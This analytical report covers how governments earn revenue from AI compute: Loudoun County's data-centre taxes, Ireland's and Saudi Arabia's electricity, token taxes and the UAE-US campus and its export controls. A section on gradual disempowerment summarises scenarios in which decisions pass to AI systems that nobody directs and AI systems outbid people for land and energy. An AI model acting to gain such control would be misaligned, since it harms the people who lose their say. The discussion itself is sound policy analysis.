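Michael Turner, the board's vice chair, recalls in the D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom* that by about 2015 companies had begun to run out of land in the industrial areas where the county wanted them. They built closer to houses, and neighbours complained about noise, power lines, diesel generators and the effect on their electricity bills. Rizer, who has promoted the industry for years, told CBS News that he regretted how close some of the buildings had come to homes.

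In March 2025 the board ended by-right approval, and most new projects now need a public hearing and a vote. A year later Amazon paid $427.3 million for a 111-acre university campus in Ashburn, where the county's data centres are most concentrated, and applied to build four data centres there by right (JoJack 2026, *Amazon data center campus plan for Ashburn hits Loudoun opposition*). The county prepared to fight the plan, although it depends on the industry for nearly half its taxes. Rizer called data centres a financial "godsend" but said that they should not be everywhere (WTOP, *Loudoun County will fight to keep Amazon data center off just-sold GW*). Amazon gave up the plan in October 2026 (Alnwick 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

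Virginia law limits how far the county can restrict data centres. According to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), the county attorney told the board in July that the state's Supreme Court generally does not allow moratoria, and that a pause probably could not apply to projects that officials approve without a board vote. In September the supervisors put off a vote on cancelling 23 projects that older rules protected, and asked for legal advice. An industry representative warned them that they were creating uncertainty for business, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*.

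On 17 November they still voted to pause new applications. Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reports that the pause will last ten months. Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, reports twelve and adds that it covers electrical substations. The pause will cost the county little for now. By Rizer's figures, companies already have 53 million square feet of data centres in Loudoun and another 44 million under development, so revenue can keep rising for years. A refusal that threatened existing income would test the voters' resolve more.

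Loudoun is weak evidence against a political resource curse, because a county inside an established democracy cannot become an autocracy, and its residents could vote and sue before the data centres arrived. Norway, too, was an established democracy when it found oil. But rentier theory also predicts that lightly taxed people will ask less of their government, and Loudoun's residents have asked for more as data-centre revenue has grown. One reason may be that they live next to the data centres, whereas oil wells in the desert disturb few voters.

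### Who pays for Loudoun's revenue

Other Virginians bear some of the cost. Since 2008 the state has exempted data centre equipment from its sales tax. Officials first expected this to cost about $1.5 million a year, according to the Loudoun Democrats' *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*, but it cost about $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The Piedmont Environmental Council puts the latest figure at $1.9 billion, more than Loudoun collects from data centres. Virginia would not recover all of that by ending the exemption, since some companies would build in other states, and that threat keeps the exemption in place. Loudoun's government lobbied to extend it.

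Ordinary electricity customers already bear some of the cost of expanding supply for data centres, according to Brookings' *The future of data centers* (2025). Loudoun accounts for nearly a quarter of the load that Dominion Energy, the main utility, serves in Virginia. A household at the other end of the state can therefore help to pay for a power line to Ashburn without receiving any of Ashburn's taxes. Some of the county's gain is a transfer from other Virginians, whereas an oil state's rent comes mostly from foreign buyers.

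### Ireland's electricity and its tax windfall

Data centres used 23 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5 per cent in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office. They accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in electricity use over those ten years. Their 2025 consumption of 7,663 gigawatt-hours is an average load of just under 0.9 gigawatts. This is already a national problem in a country of over five million people, though it is less than the load of a single one-gigawatt cluster of the kind AI companies now order.

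In early 2022 the grid operator, EirGrid, indicated that it would make no new connection offers to data centres around Dublin until about 2028. Sites that already had contracts kept adding servers, and their electricity consumption nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced the block with conditions. A large new data centre must provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its demand and supply the market when the grid is short of power. After a transition period, it must also meet 80 per cent of its yearly use from new renewable projects in Ireland. These rules make data centre operators pay for much of the capacity they need, whereas earlier sites relied on the common supply.

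Ireland's public accounts alone might suggest that the country lives on rents from computing. Corporation tax raised about €28 billion in 2024, excluding back taxes that Apple had to pay after a European court ruling, up from less than €5 billion ten years earlier. Corporation tax now provides more than a quarter of the state's tax revenue, and ten corporate groups pay over half of that tax. The government has begun to put some of the windfall into a long-term savings fund, as an oil state might.

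Most of this money has little to do with data centres. An American company can hold the foreign rights to its software or patents in an Irish subsidiary. When a customer in Germany buys a licence, the subsidiary records the sale and Ireland taxes the profit at 12.5 per cent or, for the largest groups since 2024, 15 per cent. The servers that do the customer's work may be in Frankfurt. Drug companies also pay a great deal of the tax.

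If Irish data centres earned $5 billion per gigawatt a year after costs, a 15 per cent tax on the surplus from 0.9 gigawatts would raise less than $700 million, or about 2 per cent of Ireland's corporation tax total. The $5 billion figure is the surplus in Epoch AI's main estimate at Nscale's average rental price. The calculation is rough because this surplus is not quite the same as taxable profit, but even tripling it would raise the share to only about 6 per cent. Ireland also has no equivalent of Loudoun's yearly tax on servers.

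Apple is the best example of a company whose tax payments to Ireland did not depend on a data centre there. In 2015 it announced an €850 million data centre at Athenry, in the west of Ireland. A few objectors challenged the planning permission, the courts took years over the case, and Apple dropped the project in 2018. It continued to book enormous profits in Ireland and to pay tax on them.

Ireland does have something like a resource rent, but it comes from the country's tax law and place in the European market. A change in American tax rules could take much of the money away even if every server stayed in Ireland. Marks argues that decades of hosting data centres have left Ireland a "cloud landlord" with little technology of its own, while Singapore got much further with semiconductors by investing for thirty years in universities and local design firms.

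### The cost of cheap electricity in Saudi Arabia

Unlike Ireland, Saudi Arabia offers data centres power at a low official price. Cloud companies pay $48 per megawatt-hour, while industrial customers in the United States pay about $90 on average. Marks fears that the gap between this tariff and the real cost of generation could burden the budget as data centres use a larger share of the country's electricity. That share is about 1 per cent, and KAPSARC projects that it will reach 11.6 per cent by 2030 if growth is fast.

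He gives no figure for the gap, which depends on which fuel the power stations burn. Saudi Arabia uses very roughly 400 terawatt-hours a year, so 1 per cent is about 4 terawatt-hours and 11.6 per cent is about 46. The table shows the yearly cost to the state at three possible gaps.

| Gap between real cost and tariff | Data centres use 1% | Data centres use 11.6% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 per MWh | $0.04 billion | $0.5 billion |
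| $40 per MWh | $0.16 billion | $1.9 billion |
| $100 per MWh | $0.4 billion | $4.6 billion |

The gap would be largest if the kingdom burned crude oil that it could have exported. A typical oil-fired plant needs about 1.6 barrels to make a megawatt-hour, and at December's price of $91.63 a barrel that oil is worth close to $150. Saudi Arabia still burns a lot of oil, especially in summer. New gas plants would cost far less to run, and solar power by day may cost less than the tariff, in which case there is no subsidy. Which row of the table is closest will depend on the power plants the kingdom builds, and solar power is harder to rely on for a data centre that runs all night.

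Even in the worst case, the subsidy would be under 2 per cent of Saudi government revenue, which is roughly $300 billion a year. But selling 46 terawatt-hours at $48 per megawatt-hour brings in $2.2 billion, so at a gap of $40 per megawatt-hour the subsidy would be nearly as large as the sales.

The Saudi state is also paying for the buildings. Its sovereign wealth fund finances Humain, the national AI company, and a separate infrastructure fund has committed $1.2 billion. Marks describes this as the state paying itself to absorb the cost of cheap energy, in the hope that private investors will follow. It is uncertain whether enough tenants will come. Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034, but American AI developers have committed most of their training work elsewhere until the end of 2027, and ordinary business customers can choose Virginia, Dublin or Singapore. For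 now, oil supports Saudi computing power, which contributes very little to the state budget.

If the subsidy did grow, the government could pass the cost to industry or households. It raised household electricity prices sharply in 2018 and eased discontent with cash payments to citizens and extra allowances for public employees. Saudis had no vote on the price rise or the payments. This is the familiar rentier bargain, with data centres as another expense for oil money to cover.

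### Voters can refuse and builders can leave

| | Loudoun County | Ireland | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from data centres | About $1.2 billion a year, 45% of local taxes | Perhaps 2% of corporation tax | Up to about $2 billion a year from power sales by 2030, before the cost of generation |
| Who pays | Operators, with help from Virginia's taxpayers and electricity customers | Operators, increasingly, and other electricity customers | The state, out of oil money |
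| How residents can object | Elections, hearings and lawsuits | Planning objections and lawsuits | No vote and little public protest |

An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that Americans' opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent in the four months to the summer of 2026, AGSI reports. Nearly 70 per cent of Democrats, 54 per cent of Republicans and 53 per cent of independents were opposed, as were 70 per cent of people under 30. Gallup's national figure is higher, at 70 per cent. The people polled may never have a data centre built near them, and a county that needs the money may decide differently when it receives a real offer.

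Some counties have turned down data centres despite the revenue. Prince William, next to Loudoun, expects $549.7 million from data centres in its 2027 budget, about 28 per cent of its general fund tax revenue (Potomac Local, 2026). In July 2026 its supervisors rejected a campus of nearly 2,000 acres (Kraft, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*, 2026). The same month, two developers abandoned a 2,100-acre project for 37 data centres there after years of lawsuits by residents (Broadband Breakfast, *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus*, 2026).

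Some voters have refused oil wells, but the oil stays under their land, and they or their children can change their minds. A county that refuses a data centre may lose it to another county. Virginia Business reports that developers are already looking further south for places with fewer restrictions. King George County's supervisors unanimously approved a 485-acre campus in 2025 that could eventually bring in $100 million to $120 million a year. This competition limits what any host can charge. It also protects the host's politics a little, because people have less to fight over when their government's income can move to the next county than when it comes from the only oil field.

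Loudoun can tax cloud companies so heavily partly because those that need fast connections to customers around Washington have reason to stay near its cables. Companies that train AI models are freer to move, and delay costs them a great deal, as the Carnegie researchers found. A government that can approve a site quickly, without fear of a lawsuit from the neighbours, can therefore offer them something besides cheap power. AGSI reports that American AI developers are exploring sites abroad partly for this reason, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are competing to attract them.

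## The intelligence curse: governments that live on AI revenue

Loudoun County gets nearly half of its local taxes from data centres, but most residents have jobs, and the state and federal governments still tax their wages. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to take most such jobs. They argue that governments would then get most of their revenue from taxes on AI companies and stop investing in their people, as some oil states have.

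### The argument step by step

Drago and Laine write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

1. AI replaces paid work. Companies first stop hiring junior staff and then lay off people further up, because competitors that make the switch can charge less. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work better and faster for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs.
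2. The money that companies used to spend on wages goes to the owners of the AI systems and of the chips, energy and land that these systems need.
3. Governments can no longer raise much by taxing wages, so they rely on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use AI.
4. Governments lose a reason to pay for schools, roads and fair courts, because a more productive population no longer brings in more tax.
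5. People who have no labour to withhold and little tax to refuse have a weak hand against governments and employers.

The intelligence curse combines rentier state theory, which links a government's source of income to its treatment of citizens, with the new claim that a technology could replace workers throughout the economy. An oil state needs few people to pump its oil, but it still needs soldiers, police officers and officials. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to do much of that work too, which would leave a government less dependent on its people than any oil state has been.

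Rentier theory does not clearly predict neglect, however. Beblawi described rulers who spent heavily on their citizens to keep them content. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt.

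Drago and Laine accept this explanation but don't find it reassuring. They think AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolts hopeless, so that rulers would no longer have to buy peace. This is speculation about future weapons and policing, but whether they are right could determine if an autocracy living on AI revenue treats its people as Oman has or as Equatorial Guinea has.

### Gradual disempowerment

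Three months earlier, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) had made a broader version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work and thought. A system that neglects people for long therefore harms itself. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, these systems would no longer need people, and people would have less money and leverage to steer them.

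Drago and Laine worry mostly about a small group of powerful humans. Kulveit and colleagues also expect decisions to pass to AI systems that nobody really directs, because a company whose AI chooses investments and suppliers faster than any manager can will tend to beat one that insists on human approval. This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have less and less say over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even as output grows rapidly.

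A government could try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that profit on lobbying and on winning over the public. Each success would give them more money for the next campaign. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies needed people for half their work, governments would still need those people's taxes.

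### How much American revenue comes from work

The US government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, including $1.75 trillion from payroll taxes, which fall on wages, and $2.66 trillion from the individual income tax. Wages make up about two-thirds of the income Americans report to the tax authorities. If they also account for two-thirds of the income tax, labour supplied $3.5 trillion, or 67 per cent of federal revenue. The share of the income tax that comes from wages is hard to determine because rich people pay much of the tax and get more of their income from investments. If that share is between 60 and 75 per cent, labour supplied between 64 and 71 per cent of federal revenue.

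Drago and Laine suggest that the curse may be taking hold when a rich country's sources of revenue begin to resemble those of the oil states. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. The United States is nowhere near that point, since corporation tax supplied less than 9 per cent of federal revenue in 2025. Receipts from the tax fell that year from about $530 billion to $452 billion, during an AI boom. One reason was a new law that let companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once.

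Companies could therefore replace many workers without the government collecting much of the gain. At the current 21 per cent rate, raising $3.5 trillion from corporation tax would require almost $17 trillion of taxable profit, more than half of American GDP. A government that lost its wage taxes would have to raise that rate or find something else to tax.

How far could wages shrink before the government had no choice? Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that any government could collect from labour, as a share of GDP:

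maximum = *s* / (1 + *εs*)

Here *s* is labour's share of national income, and *ε* measures how much taxable work people give up as taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of GDP when labour's share is 60 per cent, and 9.5 per cent when it is 10 per cent. Federal revenue is about 17 per cent of GDP, and the maximum drops below that only when labour's share is under 19 per cent. Raising 17 per cent of GDP from so small a share would take tax rates of around 90 per cent on wages, so a government would turn to other sources well before then. Still, the calculation suggests that losing a modest number of jobs to AI would strain the budget, but workers' taxes would still matter.

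There are early signs of job losses. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others as finding a 16 per cent rise in unemployment in entry-level jobs exposed to AI. The study instead measured a fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations compared with other workers. Some of these young workers may have found other work, and they are a small part of the workforce.

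### Government income from chip sales

Governments have begun to take money from AI chips in ways that look more like oil royalties than ordinary taxes. In August 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors later that month that this was only an "expectation" and that the government had published no regulation requiring it. Late in 2025 the administration also allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent.

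Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that President Trump had initially asked for 50 per cent of the company's China chip sales. Huang said he had offered 15 per cent and they had settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

The legal basis for the government's share of H20 sales is doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Nvidia's top lawyer had considered the arrangement illegal (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal*, 2026). Meeks was describing closed-door testimony about a deal he opposes, so his account may be one-sided. For the H200, the administration devised a 25 per cent tariff instead, according to The Intellectualist's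 *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (2026). A tariff is a tax on imports, so the government can charge it if chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China.

So far the arrangement has raised very little. The Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies by November 2026, but in July an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, said that only a very small quantity had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in a single quarter, stopped shipping them and left China out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The federal government's 25% share of those sales would be $600 million, about what it normally collects in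 an hour.

Huang values the whole Chinese market at about $100 billion a year. A 25 per cent share would be $25 billion, less than half a per cent of federal revenue. The income would still be rent, and would last only as long as the traffic did, because Washington would be charging for passage through a point it controls, much as Egypt does at the Suez Canal.

Trump has also talked about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, though White House officials had not raised the idea with the company by early December, Cameron reports. Nvidia made a net profit of $54 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026. A 10 per cent stake, about the size of the one the government took in Intel in 2025, would give the government a claim on some $22 billion of profit a year, though Nvidia would pay out only part of that in cash. The ordinary 21 per cent tax on operating profits of $64 billion a quarter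 would raise $54 billion a year before deductions. That is more than the stake and a full-scale China deal would bring in combined, but only about 1 per cent of federal revenue.

In November 2025, Taiwan began paying every citizen NT$10,000, about $320, after tax revenue far exceeded forecasts. The windfall came partly from its chip industry. Opposition parties, which held a majority in the legislature, had pushed for the payment while the government resisted. Gulf rulers make similar payments to head off demands for a vote, but Taiwan's parties were competing for voters' support.

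### Does AI income last?

Oil keeps its value in the ground while its owner does nothing, but an AI company that stops spending soon has an outdated model, and its customers can move to a rival with a better or cheaper one. On this view, nobody can collect rent from AI without reinvesting, because competition forces every owner to put the profits into the next model. A host's chips also become outdated quickly unless it keeps getting new ones.

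Drago and Laine think an oil state has some reason to educate its people for other work, because it knows that its oil or its customers will run out one day. Their example is Saudi Arabia's attempts to diversify. They think a government living on AI revenue would have no such reason, because AI will not run out and keeps improving.

Their reply and the objection can both be right, because the reply is about AI in general and the objection is about particular owners. The world's income from AI could grow for decades while individual companies and countries lose their share of it in a few years. A country that hosts other people's models would then have good reason to keep its people skilled. The United States, which has most of the chips and the leading companies, would have less reason to.

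Competition has not removed the profits so far. Nvidia's profit margins are still very high, despite its heavy spending on new designs. If competition eliminated AI companies' own profits, much of the income might go to their suppliers, and a government could tax it there.

### Would democracies cope?

Oil did most of its political harm in countries that were already autocracies, and Norway remained a full democracy. In a democracy, people who lost their jobs to AI could still vote, and they would far outnumber the owners of AI companies. Supporting them might also cost little if AI made most goods cheap.

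Drago and Laine agree that strong institutions matter. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly democratic countries did not. They doubt that many countries could copy Norway, because few have institutions as strong. They also think that institutions alone won't be enough, because countries compete. A state that spent its AI income on idle citizens could fall behind one that spent it on more chips and weapons.

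Drago and Laine draw on military history, arguing that because bronze was scarce, a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield and the rest of society. Once armies could equip ordinary men with cheaper iron, power spread more widely. They think democracy has flourished partly because industrial countries needed educated workers, and that it could lose ground if those countries stopped needing them.

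Established democracies have handled oil much better than the word "curse" implies, which is a reason for some confidence. But their governments gained oil revenue while keeping their existing income. Norwegians, for example, kept working and paying taxes. No democracy has ever had to get by without most of its citizens' labour, so Norway's record can't settle whether a democracy that lived on AI revenue would avoid the curse.

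### Jobs matter more than the location of the chips

The intelligence curse depends on AI replacing most workers, which could happen in a country with no data centres. Its companies would buy AI services from abroad, its wage taxes would shrink, and the profits would go to foreign firms. The country would no longer need its workers but would gain no rent, which could leave it worse off than an oil state. A country could also host enormous clusters while its people kept their jobs. So Loudoun County, where people still work, provides little evidence for or against the curse.

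Drago and Laine do not claim to know when AI will take over most work. They say regulation, unions, high costs and cautious managers could slow the process, and they expect tasks that are vague or hard to judge to take longest to automate. In April 2025 they expected people working with AI to outperform AI alone for at least a few more years. The length of software task that AI could complete was then doubling every seven months, and at that pace AI was almost seven years from completing month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability. METR, the research group that produced those figures, reported in November 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. If that holds, the wait is roughly half as long as Drago and Laine assumed.

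### Proposed remedies

Drago and Laine's main remedy is to keep people useful for as long as possible. They want developers to build tools that make workers more productive, and later AI models that each act for one person and earn them an income. They would also spread AI widely, so that a few companies or a government don't control all of it, and pay for defences against misuse, since a disaster could lead to calls for central control. For people who lose their work anyway, they suggest a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and pays citizens a fixed percentage. They also suggest constitutions could require governments to meet basic needs.

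Such a fund would give citizens a claim that doesn't depend on their usefulness. It would also make them dependent on whoever runs it, so it would work best if a country set it up while its voters still had bargaining power.

Irwin and colleagues propose that researchers give priority to a tax on AI output. AI models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers often charge by the token. A token tax would add a percentage to the bill. At 10 per cent, a provider would pay ten cents on every dollar of tokens sold. The customer's country would collect the tax, wherever the chips were located. That would help countries that use a lot of AI but host little of it, which are largely left out of the "compute is the new oil" argument.

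The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, because Irwin and colleagues do not want to discourage companies from investing in AI. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no tax on the tokens it bought, though purchases like these are what reduce the government's revenue from wage taxes. A 10 per cent tax would also need $35 trillion of taxable sales a year, more than American GDP, to replace what the federal government now collects in taxes on labour.

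Providers would have a reason to under-report their tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies running the models check the count. If this failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, a method borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would examine the inner workings of the model. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods don't work yet, which undercuts their claim that governments could enforce the tax with existing tools. A company running a free model on its own chips would sell no tokens, so they suggest a register of advanced chips for that case.

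One alternative is to tax the arithmetic that chips do. Irwin and colleagues object that if a provider produced the same text with half the arithmetic, its tax would halve even though the AI was replacing just as much human work. Their own token tax has a similar weakness, since it would also fall if a model did the same job in fewer tokens. They acknowledge that the United States could retaliate against foreign token taxes, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services, and suggest that countries act in groups.

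Even a token tax that worked perfectly would leave the government living on AI revenue, which is what Drago and Laine fear. A tax on consumer spending would at least give the government a reason to keep consumers able to spend. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such a tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after people who no longer work.

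## The UAE-US AI campus: who supplies and controls the chips

Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates, is a likely candidate if any government comes to live on AI revenue as the Gulf monarchies have lived on oil. It has cheap energy, a lot of money and a plan for five gigawatts of data centres. But it has to buy its AI chips from American companies, on terms the US government accepts.

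### The bargain of May 2025

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the plan in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover ten square miles, run on nuclear, solar and gas power, and offer fast connections to nearly half the world's population.

G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, is building the campus and will operate it with American partners. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, the $30 billion cluster. G42 is building it for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank (G42, 2025).

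The American government's main contribution was permission to import chips. The deal allowed for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), G42 had sought 100,000 a year for itself. That would leave the other 400,000 for American companies with data centres in the UAE. The two governments also reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other providers they approved.

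In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres that the White House described as at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt, so matching all five gigawatts would cost $220 billion, about two-fifths of the UAE's annual GDP, though other investors could provide part of it.

The UAE also had to distance its AI industry from China. In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from the UAE and Saudi Arabia because both had close ties to Chinese technology firms, according to *Trump's AI thaw* from ECFR, a European think tank. G42 then agreed to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. In the 2025 agreement, the UAE government also promised to keep American technology from unauthorized users and to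 check who was using the chips. Some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would fully cut ties with China, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

### Promised chips and delivered chips

For a long time the UAE received very few of these chips. Each sale still needed a licence, and the Commerce Department did not approve a large one until November 2025. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, if they met security and reporting requirements. That 35,000 was 7 per cent of the yearly number in the May deal. Just Security reports that the department acted only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, and that only a "first batch" had reached G42 by July 2026.

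Customers were also slow to commit. In September 2025, G42 was still negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI about renting space on the campus and had signed none of them, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025).

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the first two buildings were complete by 8 December 2026, with room for 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the planned total. The finished buildings may still hold few chips. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips fill about 100 megawatts, so the two buildings would need some 70,000, twice as many as G42's November licence allowed. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that, after Iran's attacks, the UAE now intends to spread the rest of the campus over smaller, hardened sites.

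### The export rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE from export-control groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. It made the change in a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Groups D:3 and D:4 restrict exports that could help a country make chemical and biological weapons or missiles. Because the UAE was in D:4, exporters had also needed a licence to send advanced AI chips there.

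For chips, however, the department made the UAE an exception. Chip exports to A:5 countries, and to most others, normally need no licence, but exports to the UAE still do unless they go to an organisation on a list. The UAE now ranks with NATO allies for many military goods, while an unlisted Emirati company faces a stricter rule for AI chips than companies in most of the world.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would scrap it. The law firm Covington notes that they had not formally done so by July 2026 and now rely on the rule's text to keep the licence requirement for exports to the UAE.

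The table's second column refers to Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets exporters ship many military, satellite and energy-related goods without applying for a licence each time.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Strategic Trade Authorization? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
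| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | No, but the department intends to review its applications favourably | No | None |
| Any other company, including state-owned ones | Only if the department approves it | Only if the department approves it | None |

G42 and Core42 therefore got 270 days, until 6 April 2027, to become American companies. If they miss the deadline, they will have to apply for approval like anyone else. The commerce secretary must decide such applications within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The department did not define what would make G42 an American company.

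### Chips as a reward for military help

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, attributed the upgrade to the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war on Iran (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). The UAE had been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 without getting the upgrade, so its help in the war was probably the deciding reason. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) also linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran.

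Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years. After the Iran war began, Sheikh Tahnoon and others went directly to the White House and cited India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* gives this account, based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

The United States supplies the chips, which reverses the direction of the oil trade. In 1973 Arab producers withheld oil to punish Washington. Now Washington can withhold chips, and it can also offer them as a reward for help, which it could never do with Saudi oil.

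The case also reverses the predicted sequence, in which computing power earns a host protection. The UAE first gave military help, which earned it access to computing power. The chips could still bring it protection later.

The stated reason may not be the only one. American chip companies gain a large customer, and the UAE reaffirmed its promise to invest in American data centres. Still, Just Security found it unclear what the United States received. The UAE made no new security commitments in exchange for the upgrade and no visible concessions over its relations with China or Russia. The rule makes more sense as a reward for past help, although the United States gave up a good deal of its leverage by granting it.

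### What the UAE can use as leverage

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host countries could gain influence over American technology and economic decisions if large parts of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites. A host could use that influence in a diplomatic dispute, and the cost of moving would make it hard to escape. If clusters for training AI models gathered abroad, the United States might even take on new commitments to defend them, as the concentration of chip factories in Taiwan suggests. The paper considers data centres unlikely to become as concentrated as those factories. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy made a similar argument in May 2025, urging the United States not to replace its old dependence on Gulf oil with dependence on Gulf AI.

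The UAE offers cheap energy, capital and speed. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre there took about 22 months on average, compared with 24 in the United States. The war has probably erased that small lead. Just Security describes a calculation that assumes a six-month delay, 10 per cent higher building costs and annual war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment. On these assumptions, a data centre in the UAE earns less than one in the United States. For a $30 billion cluster, the insurance alone would cost $150 million a year.

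For now, American companies could manage without the campus. If OpenAI reaches the 5 or 6 gigawatts forecast for the end of 2026, 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, fully equipped, would be about 4 per cent of its computing power. But losing a finished Stargate UAE would set the company back by a couple of months, which is enough to give the UAE some influence over it.

Emirati investment gives the UAE influence in the United States. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion there, and its foreign trade minister said in July that this was ahead of schedule. Governors and companies that benefit have a reason to speak up for the UAE. But Washington could also freeze these investments, as it froze Iran's assets in 1979 and the Russian central bank's dollar reserves in 2022. Emirati data centres in Texas would be at least as easy to freeze.

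### What keeps the UAE dependent

The UAE will need American chips for as long as it wants the campus to stay competitive. At 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, a five-gigawatt campus would hold 1.75 million. If chips last five years, the UAE would have to replace 350,000 a year to keep the campus as it is, which is 70 per cent of the 500,000 in the May 2025 deal. The number of replacements would fall as each new chip drew more power, but the UAE would still need a supplier.

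Most of the alternatives to Nvidia are American too. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes the Gulf's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia, now threatened by turmoil at the company. G42 has looked at chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. Buying them would protect it if Nvidia ran into trouble, but not if Washington refused a licence, since all three companies are American. MGX's investment in a data centre near Paris for the French AI company Mistral gives Abu Dhabi a stake in AI outside the United States and China, but not a new source of chips.

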